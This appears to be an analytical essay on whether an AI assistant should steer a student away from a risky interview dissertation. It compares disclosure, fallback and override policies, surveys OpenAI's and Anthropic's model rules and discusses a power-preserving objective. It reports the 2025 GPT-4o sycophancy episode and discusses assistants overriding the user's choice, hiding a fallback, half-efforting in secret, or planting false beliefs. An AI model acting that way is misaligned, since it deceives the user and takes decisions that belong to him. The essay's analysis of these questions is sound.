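Suppose 55% of students would finish, so the interviews are on average the better choice. The assistant supports the first five students, then steers later ones to the safe option if fewer than half of the five finished. There is a 41% chance that at most two finish. In that case, the assistant gets no further evidence about interviews, so it never corrects its mistake. If the first five do unusually well, it keeps supporting interviews and can correct its estimate from later results. Jerker Denrell and James March (2001) called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit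 on a cold one either.

To escape the trap, the assistant has to support some projects that it expects to fail. At a 45% chance of success, the student loses 4 on average compared with the safe option. It would be hard to justify assigning students to doubtful projects just to improve the assistant's forecasts. Letting students choose for themselves, knowing the estimate, avoids that problem and still provides evidence. That evidence will be somewhat too favourable, because the students who go ahead are likely to be more determined, so the assistant should not assume that those who declined would have finished as often.

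### The cost of encouragement

Despite these objections, an assistant shouldn't back whatever people propose. If it encourages ten students who each have a 30% chance of finishing, three would be expected to gain 40 each and seven to lose 40 each, leaving them on average 16 worse off than with the council records. Encouragement would have to raise their chance to 50% for them to break even, and research on intentions suggests that behaviour changes much less than motivation does. A third abandoned plan might also persuade the student that he can't finish anything.

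Developers have their own reasons to make an assistant too encouraging. A student who is told his idea is brilliant will rate the conversation highly in week one, ten weeks before anyone knows how the project turned out. An assistant trained on such ratings would learn to flatter, while training only on completed projects would make it too cautious, and the two errors would not necessarily cancel out.

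*SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow their developers' published rules, cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's widely used GPT-4o excessively flattering, although the company's Model Spec prohibited this. OpenAI suspected that changes meant to make better use of user feedback were partly responsible. Its current rules still forbid a model to tell people what it thinks they want to hear, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

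### Four policies compared

Suppose the assistant estimates that the student has a 45% chance of finishing, but students have information about themselves that the assistant lacks. Half of the students with this estimate actually have a 65% chance, and the other half have a 25% chance. After hearing the estimate, 80% of the first group and 40% of the second still choose the interviews. A fallback, here an outline and a dataset for the records project, raises the value of an abandoned project from 20 to 40. Preparing it takes time away from the interviews, so a finished project is worth 95.

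| Policy | Expected payoff | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Follow his choice silently | 56.0 | He decides without information that might change his mind |
| State the estimate and let him choose | 60.8 | He may ignore it or be discouraged by it |
| Choose the safe option for him | 60.0 | He loses the choice, and nobody learns whether he would have finished |
| Support the interviews and prepare a fallback openly | 64.8 | The fallback takes time and may look like a lack of confidence |

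The numbers are invented, but they show what each policy depends on. Stating the estimate beats choosing for him only because the more reliable students are more likely to go ahead. If students knew nothing more about themselves than the assistant does, letting them choose would be worth between 56 and 60, and on payoffs alone the assistant should impose the safe option. Someone who thinks people may choose their own risks would still let him decide, which would reduce the payoff by at most 4.

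The fallback does best because it lowers the break-even probability from 50% to 36%. Even if having a fallback discourages the student a little, it remains better than the safe option as long as his chance of finishing stays above 36%. Also telling him the estimate raises the payoff only from 64.8 to 65.1, but the assistant should do so anyway, since he will want to know what the fallback is for.

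If the assistant kept the fallback secret, the student couldn't improve it or object to the time it takes, even though the payoffs in a table might be the same. If he found out, he would have reason to wonder what else the assistant was hiding. The assistant can mention the fallback without sounding pessimistic, by saying that the records will be ready by week four in case the councillors don't reply.

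When only the student stands to lose, the assistant should give its estimate once, with reasons, then support his choice and keep a fallback ready if that takes little effort. If the estimate is 85%, the assistant can just get on with the work. Choosing for him is hard to defend unless he asked it to in advance.

### When other people would bear the loss

Now suppose two classmates plan to use his interviews in their own dissertations. Each would gain 5 if he finishes and lose 20 if he stops, and his chance of finishing is 55%. On average, the interviews are worth 4 more than the safe option to him but −6.25 to each classmate, so the three together lose 8.5. If everyone counts equally, the interviews break even when his chance of finishing is 80/130, or about 62%.

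Silently following his choice is now the worst policy, because he can accept a risk for himself but not for his classmates. Telling only him the estimate isn't enough, since they also need to know the risk before they agree to depend on him. The assistant shouldn't tell them about his abandoned podcast, because that would expose him for their benefit. It can ask him to tell them that the interviews may not be finished, and it can prepare a fallback that protects them first, such as a set of published interviews they could use instead.

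If he won't tell them and no fallback is possible, the arguments favour the safe option for the shared part of the work. The assistant should say openly that it won't help him supply interviews that others unknowingly rely on. He can still do interviews for his own dissertation, so the assistant overrides his choice only where someone else would bear the loss. The case for overriding him is stronger when the harm is serious or the people affected cannot protect themselves, and weaker when a classmate would lose only an afternoon.

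### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since replaced, aimed to give users as much autonomy as was safe, and let them override most of its default rules to avoid being paternalistic. In March 2026, OpenAI explained that it didn't want models to decide which instructions to obey based on a view of what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

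The version of 29 October 2026 calls for more judgment from models. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to handle situations that their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to 日本時事新聞, the new Spec treats two tensions as central, one between immediate instructions and long-term goals and the other between the individual's interests and society's.

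*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the passage closest to the student's case. According to that passage, a model should consider how the user might respond to overlooked consequences or to a chance to think more carefully, and may raise such points when appropriate. It may, for example, help someone reflect before sending an angry email. But it must not treat a forecast of the user's eventual choice as "a decision the user has already made". That comes close to rejecting the third premise of the argument for steering. Under these rules, the assistant can tell the student about the risk, but it can't treat its forecast that he will quit as his choice to quit.

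Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, takes a similar position. It says Claude should care about people's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. When a legal activity endangers only the person who wants help with it, Claude should generally err on the side of their autonomy. It should also give honest opinions, avoid flattery, and either do its best at a task or make clear where it is holding back. Secretly making only half an effort on the student's interviews would break that last rule. Mowshowitz thinks the two documents differ in style, with OpenAI relying on rules of action and Anthropic emphasising character and virtue.

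Both companies therefore favour telling the student about the risk and letting him choose. But neither says how likely failure must be before a model should raise it unasked, or whether a forecast may rest on facts such as his job at the café. OpenAI warns against turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture, so mentioning the risk every week would presumably be too much, but a student may have forgotten a single warning by week six. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, and so give little guidance in hard cases.

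The rules on third parties are also incomplete. According to 日本時事新聞, a model needs explicit and specific permission before it affects others in ways that go beyond social norms. But being let down by a friend's unfinished project is fairly normal, and the report doesn't describe a rule for deciding whether the student's permission is enough when his classmates bear the loss.

The developer may have something at stake too. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that developers direct an application within limits set by OpenAI, and users direct the model within limits set by the developer. A university that wanted better completion rates could tell its assistant to recommend only safe topics. The order of authority would be a reason to follow the university's instruction, while the values of honesty and human agency would be reasons to at least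 tell the student that other topics exist. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, so an assistant may not always behave as the published rules describe.

### Protecting people's power instead of guessing their goals

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose that an AI agent should instead keep people able to reach a wide range of goals, without trying to work out which goal they have. They argue that people's preferences change and that nobody can identify them reliably from behaviour.

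Their measure takes each goal a person might have and asks how likely the person would be to reach it if they tried, given their limited rationality and what others do. It raises each probability to a power ζ (zeta), which Heitzig and Potham set to 2 in their experiment, adds up the results and takes the logarithm to base 2:

Power = log₂ (sum over all goals of [chance of reaching the goal]²)

Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a power of log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in total, can reach each outcome with probability ½. The squares of these probabilities add up to 4 × ¼ = 1, which gives a power of log₂ 1, or 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities therefore rewards an agent for making people's options more reliable.

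In a rough version of the student's case, he could end up with an interview dissertation, a records dissertation or neither. Suppose that, with the assistant's help, he would have a 45% chance of completing the first if he tried and a 95% chance of completing the second, and that he could certainly end up with neither if he chose. His power is log₂ (0.2025 + 0.9025 + 1), or 1.07 bits. If the assistant refused to help with interviews and his chance of completing them fell to 10%, his power would be 0.94 bits. The assistant would therefore keep the interviews open to him even though he will probably not finish them. It would increase his power further by making him more likely to finish, for instance by dividing the work into smaller steps.

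Some of the behaviour that Heitzig and Potham derive would suit an assistant. The agent avoids overwhelming people with options, because a person who chooses badly from a long list has less effective power. It also asks for confirmation before carrying out a command, especially an irreversible one. In a simple model where people make mistakes 10% of the time, it asks twice and then obeys.

Under this proposal, the agent still has to make forecasts. It gives people the means to harm themselves only if it predicts that they are rational enough and very unlikely to do so. If the student would lose his degree, and with it many later options, by abandoning his dissertation, the agent might refuse to help with the interviews for much the same reason as an assistant that steers him would.

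Heitzig and Potham note that the agent might also give people false beliefs about one another when true beliefs would lead to worse results. For example, it could tell the student that all his classmates finish their interviews, to keep him going. They suggest a penalty for this. Without one, the objective conflicts with the honesty that OpenAI and Anthropic require.

The measure protects third parties better than a simple sum would. With the recommended settings, the agent can't justify taking away one person's last choice between two options by giving more power to somebody who already has at least that much. It would still accept smaller losses for some people in exchange for giving others more power, so it might let the student's classmates run some risk for his sake.

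So far, Heitzig and Potham have tested the idea only in a small simulated grid, where a locked door stood between a person and the square they wanted to reach. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The door was the person's only obstacle, whereas the student could stop in week six even with no outside obstacles.
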